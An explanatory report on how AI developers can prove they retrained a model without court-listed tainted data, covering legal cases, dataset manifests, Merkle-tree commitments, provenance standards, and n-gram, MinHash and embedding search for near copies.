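# Training data manifests, provenance logs and reproducible runs as proof of clean retraining

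## The claim to be proved and the records offered for it

Developers train AI models on very large collections of text, images and other data, and sometimes they had no right to use part of it. A court order, judgment or settlement may then require a model that has not learned from that part, called the tainted data. Clean retraining means training a replacement model without the tainted data or anything the ruling or settlement treats as derived from it.

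A developer that has retrained a model cleanly still has to persuade others that it has. The finished model provides only limited evidence. A tester can sometimes get a model to reproduce a page of a book, which is strong evidence that the book was in the training data, but failing to get a page doesn't show that the book was absent. The developer may therefore offer lists of the training data, records of where each ingredient came from, and logs of the training run, and may invite a third party to repeat all or part of the run.

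### Training, and why deletion afterwards is different

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a law review article on orders to delete models, explains them as the strengths of the connections between a network's simulated neurons. Training sets the weights, which together determine the model's output for a given input.

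The developer first gathers a corpus, the whole body of training text, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The weights start at random values. The training program takes a small portion of the corpus, a batch, and has the model predict each next token in it. It measures the errors and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made them smaller. Then it takes the next batch. In its simplest form one step looks like this:

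wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · g(wₜ, Bₜ)

Here wₜ is the set of all weights after t steps, Bₜ is the batch, g is the direction in which the error on that batch grows fastest, and η is the step size. Real training programs add refinements but keep this form. Chance enters through the starting weights and the order of the batches, which the computer derives from a seed, a single number that produces the same sequence of "random" draws each time. Because a run can last for weeks and machines fail, the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, from time to time.

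In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens, including 200,000 books that a court now lists by name as tainted. At about 100,000 tokens each, the books make up 20 billion tokens, or 1% of the corpus. The court orders the developer to train a model of the same size on 2 trillion tokens again, without the books. If each batch holds 4 million tokens, the run takes 500,000 steps. In an evenly shuffled corpus, the average batch of the original run held about 40,000 tokens from the books, so practically every step used them.

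Deleting the books from the developer's disks does not change any of the model's 7 billion weights. As Wilf-Townsend notes, a model still works after its training data is deleted, and its weights can contain complete or nearly complete copies of parts of that data. The developer also cannot subtract the books' share of the updates afterwards because, as the formula shows, each update depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier batch. Removing the books from the first batch would change every later update, including those from batches that contained none of the books. In *Explaining model disgorgement*, LaLonde compares the task to getting the butter back out of a baked cake.

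Machine unlearning is a middle way, in which engineers adjust the trained weights to reduce the effect of particular data. LaLonde reports that researchers at Amazon Web Services class unlearning among the probabilistic methods and retraining among the deterministic ones. Unlearning reduces a measured influence to almost zero, so any later dispute is about the measurement. Retraining needs no such measurement if the developer really did leave the data out, because the books cannot have shaped weights from a run that used neither them nor anything derived from them. Any dispute is then about whether the run happened as the developer describes it.

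Retraining is more expensive. LaLonde adds that it becomes less practical as networks grow, and that a retrained model may behave differently enough from the old one to disrupt whatever people had built on it. A developer can limit these problems by training separate small models on separate parts of the data and retraining only those trained on the tainted part, but it has to plan for this before the first run.

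### What regulators and courts have asked for

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, first ordered a company to delete models in 2019. It accused Cambridge Analytica of deceptively collecting personal information from Facebook users and training advertising algorithms on it. The order required the company to delete the data and any work product, including algorithms, that originated "in whole or in part" from it. LaLonde counts four more such cases, against Everalbum, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) with its subsidiary Kurbo, Ring and Edmodo.

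Wilf-Townsend calls the formula a "no bad bytes" rule, because it condemns a model however small the unlawful fraction of its data and whether or not that fraction did any harm. He considers this potentially far out of proportion, given that the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. He would have courts weigh the developer's culpability, the hardship on each side and milder remedies. His objection has force in the hypothetical case, where 1% of the corpus would condemn the whole model. But the formula also affects what a developer must prove, because under a retraining order that adopts it, showing that only a few of the books remain would establish a breach.

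The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* in the Everalbum case sets out what counts as proof of compliance. Everalbum ran a photo storage app, Ever, and trained face recognition on its users' pictures. The order, which became final in May 2021, gave the company 90 days to delete any model or algorithm developed in whole or in part with the users' biometric information. As evidence, the company had to provide a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. It also had to keep "all records necessary to demonstrate full compliance" and produce records within ten days of a written request. The FTC could therefore have asked for training logs, but the order did not specify which logs the company had to make.

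A year later the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported that it had submitted the sworn statements on time. It also wrote that the training images for the face recognition technology it was selling came only from public datasets, consenting employees, and suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area whose contracts required them to obtain consent. It said that none came from Ever. A developer that retrained its model would make nearly the same claim. Paravision's claim may well have been true, but the company named only kinds of sources, not individual images, so an outsider has nothing to compare against a list of Ever photographs.

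A more recent case went less far. In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which it accused of passing users' photos and other data to an unrelated company against its own privacy promises. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas to misrepresent their privacy practices and requires nobody to delete data or models. The recipient, the face recognition company Clarifai, deleted them anyway. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, which included 3 million photos, and told a congresswoman's office nine days later that the models trained on it were gone too. It did not respond when Reuters asked how many models there had been or how long they had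 been in use. (The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of any wrongdoing.)

The FTC may be becoming less willing to order this remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador, who said that people see the deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". The FTC still orders companies to delete data alone. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it gave final approval on 5 June 2026 to a consent order against the school software vendor Illuminate Education over a data breach. *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2026) lists the deletion of unnecessary data among the order's terms.

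When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no court had ruled on model deletion and no statute specifically provided for it. The largest copyright case so far ended in a settlement that requires no change to the models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the Claude models over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that the court held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but rejected that defence for downloading the pirated copies and keeping them in a general library. The parties settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the number of works at 482,460.

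Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and the copies made from them. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) gives the deadline as 30 days from final judgment or from the end of any duty to preserve the material for litigation, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* mentions a written certification. The settlement does not require retraining. Anthropic had represented that neither of the two libraries was in the training corpus of any commercially released language model. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), from one of the firms acting for the authors, describes this statement as a certification within the agreement itself. If the statement is right, there was no commercial model to rebuild. The authors' lawyers had some basis for judging it, since the court found that extensive discovery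 had left each side reasonably well informed, but what they learned is not a proof that an outsider can check.

The settlement also allows later disputes over training. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), the authors release claims about past copying and training but grant no licence to train. They keep all claims about model outputs and about anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025. The release takes effect only once any appeals are over, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several objectors have appealed.

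In another case against the same company, *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers sought a preliminary injunction to keep their song lyrics out of future training. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* recounts that the publishers expressly said they were not asking Anthropic to retrain existing models or withdraw them from the market. Judge Eumi K. Lee refused even this narrower request on 25 March 2025. The publishers had not shown irreparable harm, and had not said how many songs the injunction would cover or given Anthropic a definite way to find out. Failing to define the set of songs would also defeat an order to retrain, because nobody can prove that an open-ended set of works is absent from the training data. The *Bartz* parties avoided this problem with a closed list that gives each book's title, author, publisher,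 ISBN or Amazon number, and copyright registration number. The court in the hypothetical case has issued a list of that kind.

The Everalbum order, the OkCupid order and the *Bartz* settlement do not require a developer to retrain, so none of them specifies how to prove retraining. The claim itself therefore has to determine what the proof must contain.

### Four claims in one sentence

"We retrained the model without the books" sounds like a single statement. It contains four, and any one of them can be false while the rest are true:

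1. The declared corpus is clean: none of the 200,000 books is in the data that the developer says it used.
2. The run read only that corpus.
3. Nothing derived from the tainted data entered by another route.
4. The model in use came from that run.

The developer needs all four to be true, and doubts about them add up. A judge who is 95% sure of each and treats them as independent should be only about 81% sure that all four are true.

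Statements like those in the legal cases differ in how much they cover. As reported by the *National Law Review*, Anthropic's representation covers the training corpus of its released models but not indirect influence. Paravision's denial covers a little more, because the Everalbum order defines the forbidden information to include face embeddings, which are strings of numbers computed from a photograph. In that denial, Paravision does not mention whether a newer model had inherited weights from an older one.

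To support the claim that the corpus is clean, the developer offers a dataset manifest, which lists every item in the corpus with its hash and usually its source. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. The developer can also publish or deposit a hash of the whole manifest before training begins. This commitment prevents the developer from altering the list later without anyone noticing. The claim can be false even if the developer is honest, for instance if a web crawl picked up one of the books from a pirate site under a file name that nobody recognised.

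However, a list of files does not record what a program read. The developer could submit a clean manifest and still train on the books as undeclared data. To address this suspicion, it offers a training transcript, which describes the run step by step and consists of the data order, settings, code, seeds and checkpoints. A third party can load one checkpoint, train on the batches listed in the transcript, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. This is called a replay, and the stretch between two saved checkpoints is a segment. If the hypothetical developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, its run has 500 segments of 4 billion tokens each. Replaying all of them would take about as much computing as the training did, so an auditor will probably want to replay only a few.

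Both of these records can be accurate even if the books influenced the new model. The developer might save time by starting the new run from a checkpoint of the old model, or by having the old model write some of the new training text. Either could pass on the books' influence without a page of any listed book appearing in the corpus. To address this, the developer offers lineage records, which state where data or weights came from and every step that transformed them. How far back they must go depends on the order. The FTC's "in whole or in part" wording extends far back through a model's ancestry, while an order that only bans copies of the books might allow an inherited checkpoint.

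The last claim is that the model the developer serves to customers is the one the audited run produced. A developer could carry out a faultless retraining, show it to the auditor and keep serving the old model, or it could train the new model further on data it never logged. As evidence, the developer offers the hash of the final checkpoint, which the auditor compares with the hash of the weights on the machines that answer customers' requests. The hashes match only if the files are identical. Developers commonly convert weights to a more compact format before serving them, which changes the hash even if the developer is honest, so the auditor also needs a record of any conversion.

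## How a dataset manifest is made and what its hashes establish

To show that the declared corpus is clean, the developer in the hypothetical case hands over its dataset manifest. The manifest is useful only if it describes what the training program reads, which is token shards rather than the original books and web pages. Token shards are large files in which each number stands for one token. Several other programs process the text before it reaches this form, and most of them change it.

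### From raw files to token shards

The developer starts by acquiring raw files, such as web pages, papers and code. It should hash each file on arrival and record the address and date of the download, because the file will no longer match copies that other people hold once it has been processed. An extraction program then strips the menus and markup from web pages and turns PDFs into plain text. The extracted text has different bytes and therefore a different hash, so someone who knows only the hash of a pirated e-book will not find it among the hashes of the extracted texts. The manifest therefore needs the hashes from before and after extraction and the exact version of the extraction program. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident pipeline for audio data, covers both hashes with a single entry, which is computed from a recording's identifier, its label, the hash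 of the sound file and the hash of the extracted features.

Filtering and deduplication come next, and both remove documents. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the web pages used to train OLMo 2, a language model with openly published training data, are the top 10% of an already deduplicated collection, selected by a quality classifier. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, developers deduplicate both by web address and by document. These steps are easy to account for in a clean retraining, because a document dropped by mistake cannot taint the retrained model. The developer only has to show that every remaining document came from a listed raw file.

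Steps that change or generate text need more documentation. The pipeline in *From Data to Device* (2026), which produced the German-language model ELMOD, anonymises training data and generates synthetic text from its most educational documents. An anonymised page no longer has the same hash as the original, and a synthetic text has no raw file. The manifest should name the model that generated each synthetic text and the source documents.

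A tokenizer then converts the text into numbers. The tokenizer is also a file, and the manifest should include its hash because a different tokenizer would produce different shards from the same text. The same tokenizer converts the same text into the same numbers for anyone who runs it, so an auditor can repeat this step exactly for any document.

Mixing sets how much of each source goes into the run. OLMo 2's main mix has seven components, and *OLMo-Detect* reports that the 7-billion-weight model trained on it once, for 4 trillion tokens, while the 32-billion-weight model trained on it one and a half times. The list of documents is the same for both models, so the developer must also record how many times each run was meant to use each document.

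Finally, the program joins the documents, cuts them into sequences of fixed length and shuffles the sequences using a seed. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on OLMo 2's successor, gives a length of 8,192 tokens for most of the training. At that length, a book of 100,000 tokens ends up in at least 13 pieces, scattered over many shards. No shard has the same hash as the book, so the developer needs to hash the shards too and keep an index of which document supplied each stretch of each shard.

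*Poisoned Acoustics* would have each stage of the pipeline sign its output before the next stage uses it, and would have the training program refuse to start if the data do not match. That design protects a developer against an intruder who tampers with its data. In a dispute over retraining the developer itself is the suspect, and it holds the signing keys. The chain of hashes helps a court mainly because an outsider can repeat any link of it. An auditor can draw sequences from the shards at random, trace each one back to its raw file, and run the extraction and the tokenizer again. If a fraction f of the sequences has a false origin, n draws find at least one of them with probability

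1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the developer had hidden all 200,000 books in the shards behind invented entries, f would be 1%, and an auditor making 300 draws would have a 95% chance of finding a piece of one. If only 20 books were hidden, the auditor would need about 3 million draws for the same chance. Sampling is therefore a good way to expose large-scale fraud, but it is poorly suited to confirming that no books remain, which a "no bad bytes" order requires.

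### Hashes and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Two different files could share a hash, but nobody has found such a pair for SHA-256, and a deliberate search would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts. The difficulty of finding a pair matters more here than in most uses of hashes, because the developer being checked chooses the files. With MD5, an older function, anyone can construct two different files with the same hash on an ordinary computer, so a developer could list the harmless one in the manifest and train on the other.

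Hashing takes very little compute. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gives the size of OLMo 2's pre-training mix as 22.4 terabytes uncompressed. A single processor core working at one gigabyte per second would hash all of it in a little over six hours. The resulting list is harder to handle. If the hypothetical corpus has 2 billion documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, their hashes alone fill 64 gigabytes.

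A Merkle tree condenses such a list into one hash. The developer hashes the documents, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash, the root, is left. Here is a tree for eight documents, with their hashes shortened to two digits and sorted:

```
                       R
               /               \
           P                       Q
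        /     \                 /     \
      A         B             C         D
     / \       / \           / \       / \
   0c   1f   3a   58       7e   91   b4   e2
```

A is the hash of 0c and 1f joined end to end, P is the hash of A and B joined, and so on. Changing any document changes its hash and every hash above it, up to the root, R. Publishing R therefore commits the developer to all eight documents.

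Suppose that an auditor holds R and wants to know whether the document with hash 3a is in the tree. The developer supplies the document and three hashes: 58, A and Q. The auditor hashes the document to get 3a, then computes

B = H(3a ‖ 58), P = H(A ‖ B), R = H(P ‖ Q)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". If the result equals the published root, the document is in the tree. The proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents, so for 2 billion of them it takes 31 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

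Because the leaves are sorted, the developer can also prove that a hash is absent. If a tainted file has the hash 66, the developer proves that 58 is at position 4 in the tree and 7e is at position 5. The auditor can work out these positions from whether each supplied hash joins on the left or on the right. In a sorted list, 66 would have to be between 58 and 7e, but their positions are adjacent, so it is not in the tree. Two such proofs for each of the 200,000 books would take up about 400 megabytes, and the auditor would learn almost nothing about the corpus apart from the neighbouring hashes.

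This proof fails if the tree is not sorted. A dishonest developer could put 66 in the last position instead of e2 and still show 58 and 7e next to each other. Someone therefore has to read the whole list of hashes once to check the order, or the developer can use a sparse Merkle tree, in which every possible hash has one fixed position, and prove that the position for 66 is empty. Either proof covers only one exact string of bytes, so it doesn't rule out a copy of the book with different line breaks, which has a different hash.

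Researchers usually design these commitments for other purposes, and their choices can make absence harder to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hashes each item together with its source, licence and a digest of its preprocessing. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes adding a secret random number so that outsiders cannot guess what a hash stands for. With either method, someone who holds only the book cannot compute the hash to look for. A developer that wants to prove absence should sort the tree by the plain hash of each document and store the other details beside it. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, includes each item's position in its hash. This fixes the order of the data, which a replay needs, but again prevents lookup by content. The developer would need one tree sorted by hash and another in training order, and someone with full access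 would have to confirm that both contain the same documents.

### When the manifest existed

A root commits the developer only once somebody else has a copy of it. The simplest arrangement is a trusted timestamp. The developer sends the root to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the two together without seeing the data. A court then has to trust the service's clock and the security of its signing key.

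A public append-only log needs less trust. Its operator adds each entry to a growing Merkle tree and regularly publishes the new root. Outsiders who keep the old roots can check that every later tree still contains all the earlier entries, so a backdated entry would conflict with the saved roots. *Poisoned Acoustics* suggests git, Certificate Transparency or a blockchain for this. Git, a version control system, is the weakest of the three because whoever makes an entry also sets its date, and can rewrite the history later unless others have kept copies.

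The manifest's date matters because a developer that writes it for the court already knows which books the court is looking for, and can delete 200,000 rows from the list of everything it used. If the developer committed to the manifest before training, it would have had to plan the deception in advance. It also could not add an innocent source for a passage if the model later recited one of the books the court is looking for. *OVIG* also fixes the initial weights, the ordered dataset and the training rules before the first step, so that checkers can work out in advance which batch belongs to which step.

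A timestamp only proves that a manifest existed by a certain date. The developer might have timestamped ten different manifests and shown the court the most convenient one. A retraining order could prevent this by requiring the developer to deposit a single root with the court or the auditor before training begins. The order should also allow for honest changes of plan. *Olmo 3* describes a 7-billion-weight model whose developers started with a schedule for 5 trillion tokens and stretched its second half to reach 5.93 trillion. A developer that changes its data during a run can deposit a dated supplement before training on the new material.

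### What the existing formats record

Several standards exist for such records, though they were mostly designed for data sharing or software security. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset's files and how to load them. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) for version 1.1 lets a publisher attach an origin, a processing step and terms of use to all or part of a dataset, and can trace the origin of individual values. MLCommons (2026) promotes this as provenance "for complete data lineage", but the publisher can leave it out. Hashes are also optional, though the specification strongly recommends them for versioned datasets and advises against them for files that are still changing. Several values labelled SHA-256 in its examples have only 32 hexadecimal digits, half the correct length. These are only illustrations, but they give auditors a good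 reason to recompute hashes instead of just reading them.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, is a format for listing software components and their licences. SPDX's *Specifications* gives 3.0 as the current version, and SPDX (2026) has released a 3.1 candidate for testing. To conform to the profile described in SPDX's *Dataset*, a record must give each dataset exactly one declared licence, which the supplier states, and exactly one concluded licence, which the record's author believes to be correct. That distinction could be very useful in a copyright dispute. The profile's conformance rules do not mention hashes.

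CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, is a bill of materials, an inventory of a product's parts. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Specification* (2025) lists version 1.7 as current. For machine learning, OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, offers two ways to declare training data. A developer can write a short entry with a name, a label such as "private" and a web address, none of which identifies the exact contents of the dataset. The developer can also declare the dataset as a separate component, which the guide's examples identify by a commit hash, a code for one version of a repository. The guide recommends this second method for most security and compliance work. In its example, two different datasets have the same name, evidently by mistake, and only the identifiers distinguish them. Version 1.7 also introduced citations. OWASP's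 *CycloneDX v1.7 released* explains that these state the source of a piece of information and who is responsible for it, so a court could use them to decide whom to question.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of companies, wrote its provenance standards for data that firms exchange. OASIS (2025), a standards organisation, announced a committee to develop them further. Its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) presents a draft dated 7 May 2026 that covers the origin, movement, integrity and quality of data. These records describe a dataset as a whole. They can identify the supplier of a collection of e-books, but a buyer would have to search the collection itself to find a particular title.

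The formats from software security depend much more on hashes. In-toto defines a signed statement about one or more files, each identified by its hash. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, builds on in-toto to record which system produced a file, from which inputs and with which settings. For a training run, such a record would link the final weights to the shards. It comes closer than the dataset formats to the claim that the run read only the declared corpus, but the SLSA specification requires only a best effort to list all inputs, so a record could omit a shard and still conform.

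OpenSSF Model Signing covers a bundle of files with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signed list gives the hash of every file, which may include datasets as well as weights. Fields for the sources of training data were only planned when it was published. The signature would help an auditor confirm that the weights on a server are the ones the developer signed, but not what they were trained on.

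A workable manifest for the hypothetical developer would probably combine Croissant or CycloneDX for the descriptions, a Merkle tree over the individual documents, and an in-toto statement to sign the root. None of these formats requires the developer to list every document with its hash, so a court that wants such a list has to specify it in its order.

### What the law already makes developers publish

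Statutes require much coarser disclosures. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers name the large public datasets they used, describe other sources in general terms, and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary covers twelve points, including the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, whether any of the data is under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed it.

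A developer could comply with both laws without naming any books. A pirate site that contributed a small share of the text might also be missing from the list of domains, and neither law requires hashes. The summaries can still expose a false manifest. If a developer told the EU that it had scraped a certain domain for the model, but its manifest has no entry from that domain, it would need to explain the discrepancy.

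### What a correct hash leaves open

Even a complete manifest with correct hashes is weak evidence of where the files came from. Each hash is computed from a file's bytes, but a person or program run by the developer fills in the source. A pirated e-book has the same hash whether its entry lists the pirate site or a licensed supplier. An auditor who doubts an entry has to ask the supplier for a delivery record or, for a web page, download it again and compare. No calculation on the files can establish whether they are held legally either, because two companies can hold identical files when only one has a licence.

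The list may also be incomplete. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* raises this problem with the 2026 baseline for software bills of materials from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and 17 other organisations. The baseline went from seven minimum fields to 17 and now includes hashes. The extra fields add detail to each entry but don't reveal entries the author left out.

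A commitment to a dataset does not prove that the model was trained on it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its commitments protect the integrity of records and do not prove that the training computation was correct. But it also states that the root binds the trainer to "the exact dataset used", although the root binds the trainer only to the dataset it committed to. The committed dataset can differ from the one used even when there is no undeclared data. *Olmo 3* reports that the developers planned to train the 32-billion-weight model on one pass over 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion, leaving out about 7% of the planned data. An accurate manifest of the full mix would still have listed text that the model was not trained on.

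## Showing that named works are not in the corpus

The hypothetical developer can use the sorted Merkle tree from its manifest to prove that none of the 200,000 listed e-book files is in its corpus. This proves very little about whether the corpus contains the books in those files, because a copy with one changed character has an unrelated hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

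To search the corpus for the books, an examiner needs access to its text, ideally decoded from the token shards, and a reference copy of every tainted book. A list of titles and ISBNs like the one in *Bartz* doesn't supply those copies. If an order also requires the developer to destroy its pirated files, it should first specify who will provide the texts for the search.

### Four ways to search

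The simplest improvement on a file hash is to normalize the text first. A program puts everything in lower case, removes punctuation and line breaks, and rejoins words that a printer hyphenated at the end of a line. The examiner does this to both the books and the corpus, then hashes each paragraph separately. Two e-books with the same wording but different formatting will then match almost everywhere. One misread letter still changes the hash of its paragraph, so the method works badly on poor scans, but it takes little work and improves the results of the other three methods.

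The examiner can take n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) from each book and look them up in an index of the whole corpus. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes such an index over 5 trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so a program can find them much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or 14 terabytes for the hypothetical corpus. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting the occurrences of one n-gram took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The program can also retrieve the documents that contain a phrase, so the examiner can read each match in context.

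Suppose the examiner cuts every book into consecutive blocks of 50 tokens. That makes 2,000 blocks per book and 400 million lookups, which would take about 93 days one after another, or about a day with 100 running in parallel. Any copied passage of at least 99 tokens contains at least one complete block. The method can also detect a whole book despite many accidental errors. If scanning software misread one token in ten at random, each block would have only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of surviving intact, but a full copy of the book would still contain about ten matching blocks. Short excerpts are easier to miss, and anyone who deliberately changes one token in every block can hide a whole book. Shorter blocks find more of these cases but also match ordinary phrases such as "at the end of the".

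MinHash compares whole documents. It treats each one as the set of its short n-grams and estimates the Jaccard similarity s of two documents, the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing 200,000 books with 2 billion documents directly would take 400 trillion comparisons. Instead, a program hashes every n-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest value. Two documents have the same smallest value with probability s, because each n-gram in the combined set is equally likely to produce the smallest value overall, and the two documents' values match only if that n-gram is in both. The program repeats this with many hash functions to estimate s.

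Locality-sensitive hashing then picks out the pairs worth checking. It divides the values into b bands of r values each and selects a pair if all r values agree in at least one band. One band agrees with probability sʳ, so all b bands fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, and the program catches the pair with probability

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

The choice of r and b has a large effect on the borderline cases:

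| Jaccard similarity | Caught with r = 5, b = 20 | Caught with r = 3, b = 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 3% |

Developers already use such schemes to remove near-duplicate documents. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) lists GPT-3 and Gopher among the models whose training data went through one. A developer that misses a duplicate only wastes a little computing, but an examiner who misses a tainted book may certify a developer as compliant when it is in breach. The examiner should therefore prefer settings like those on the right, even though they produce many more false candidates to check.

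MinHash also works badly when texts differ in length. If an anthology contains a tainted book word for word alongside nine others of the same length, the similarity between book and anthology is about 0.1, and the stricter settings will almost certainly miss the match. The examiner has to cut both texts into passages of similar length or rely on n-gram lookup instead.

Embedding search is the only one of these methods that can find a text with entirely different wording. A model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The examiner then looks for the corpus passages whose embeddings are closest to those of each passage in a book. This can find paraphrases and, if the model handles several languages, translations. Running an embedding model with 100 million weights over the hypothetical corpus would take, by the usual rules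 of thumb, about half a percent of the computing that trained the 7-billion-weight model. The results are difficult to interpret, though, because two independent histories of the same battle may have closer embeddings than a novel and a free translation of it. No distance between embeddings proves copying, so people have to read the passages the search finds.

### How much a model learns from near copies

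Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested whether altered copies of a passage help a model memorize it. They used four small models, including Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They had a language model write 100-token passages and randomly chose whether to add each one, together with a set of altered versions, to the training data or leave them all out. After further training, they measured how well the model's predictions separated the added passages from the others. They then repeated the experiment with exact copies to find how many would have the same effect.

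A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced contributed 60% to 65% as much to memorization as an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, it contributed 13% to 19% as much. Inserting a random token after every 20 tokens of the original left 83% of the effect, but a search for matching 50-token runs would miss the altered copy.

Meaning mattered much less than wording. Paraphrases by three language models contributed only 13% to 34%, and those that shared more four-token runs with the original contributed more. This is fairly good news for a court mainly worried about memorization, because a search for shared wording covers most of what causes it. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

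They also looked for near copies in SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They picked 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times. On average, each had about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing every version that shared a 50-token run with the original would still have left about 2,500 within 20 edits. Some of the repetition came from templates, such as Wikipedia's near-identical articles on French communes. The team deliberately chose text that recurs often, so these figures don't describe an average page of a novel, but a famous speech or a much-quoted opening chapter might well have a similar number of near copies.

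In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran what amounts to a small-scale clean retraining. They trained models with between 350 million and 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers deleted these 50-token sequences wherever they occurred in the data and trained a new model from scratch.

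The new model completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word, although no exact copy was left in its training data. The researchers repeated the experiment with stricter filters. Even when the strictest filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence, the model still completed about 1% of the sequences. The researchers picked a few of the completed sequences at random, searched the original data for similar text, and in every case found near-duplicates that the filter had missed. With the strictest filter, more of the completed sequences were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having been trained on that particular sequence.

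Given the 40% figure, exact matching is a risky way to remove the books. The 1% figure helps an honest developer, because it means a retrained model can recite a short passage even after a very thorough removal. But a sequence of 50 tokens is only two or three lines of print. If the hypothetical model recited a whole page of a tainted novel, that would be much harder for the developer to explain.

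Liu and colleagues also showed that someone who has a text can construct training data that shares no n-gram with it, for any reasonable n, but still causes a fine-tuned model to reproduce it. They argue that the definitions are at fault because they cover only the finished data and not what the person preparing it knew. An examiner who suspects deliberate evasion should therefore also ask how the developer produced any unusual text in the corpus. The manifest's entries for generated and altered documents are a good place to start.

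### Deciding how much overlap counts

Before a search can show that a book is absent from the corpus, someone must decide how much of its text would count as the book being present. Suppose a review of 1,000 tokens quotes three passages of 60 tokens each from one of the 200,000 books. The quotations make up 18% of the review but 0.18% of the book. An order that forbids any part of a listed book would require the developer to delete the review, while one that forbids substantial copies would let it stay. However, if 500 reviews each quoted different passages, together they could contain 90% of the book. Since models can assemble a text from scattered fragments, an order needs to limit how much of each book can appear in the whole corpus as well as in each document.

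Some matches do not come from the tainted copy. If a listed book reprints a Shakespeare sonnet, every other copy of the sonnet in the corpus will match the book. The same happens with Bible verses, statutes and publishers' standard copyright notices. The parties can agree on a reference collection of such material and have the examiner ignore any run of tokens that also occurs there.

Translations and summaries raise a legal question before a technical one. In US copyright law, a translation is a derivative work and generally needs the owner's permission, whereas a summary that conveys only a book's facts and ideas generally does not. The FTC's "in whole or in part" formula, applied to books, could arguably cover both. N-gram search will find hardly any of either, so an order that includes them commits the parties to embedding search and a good deal of human reading. (A summary written by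 a model that had itself trained on the books adds a further problem, which is the indirect influence of tainted data.)

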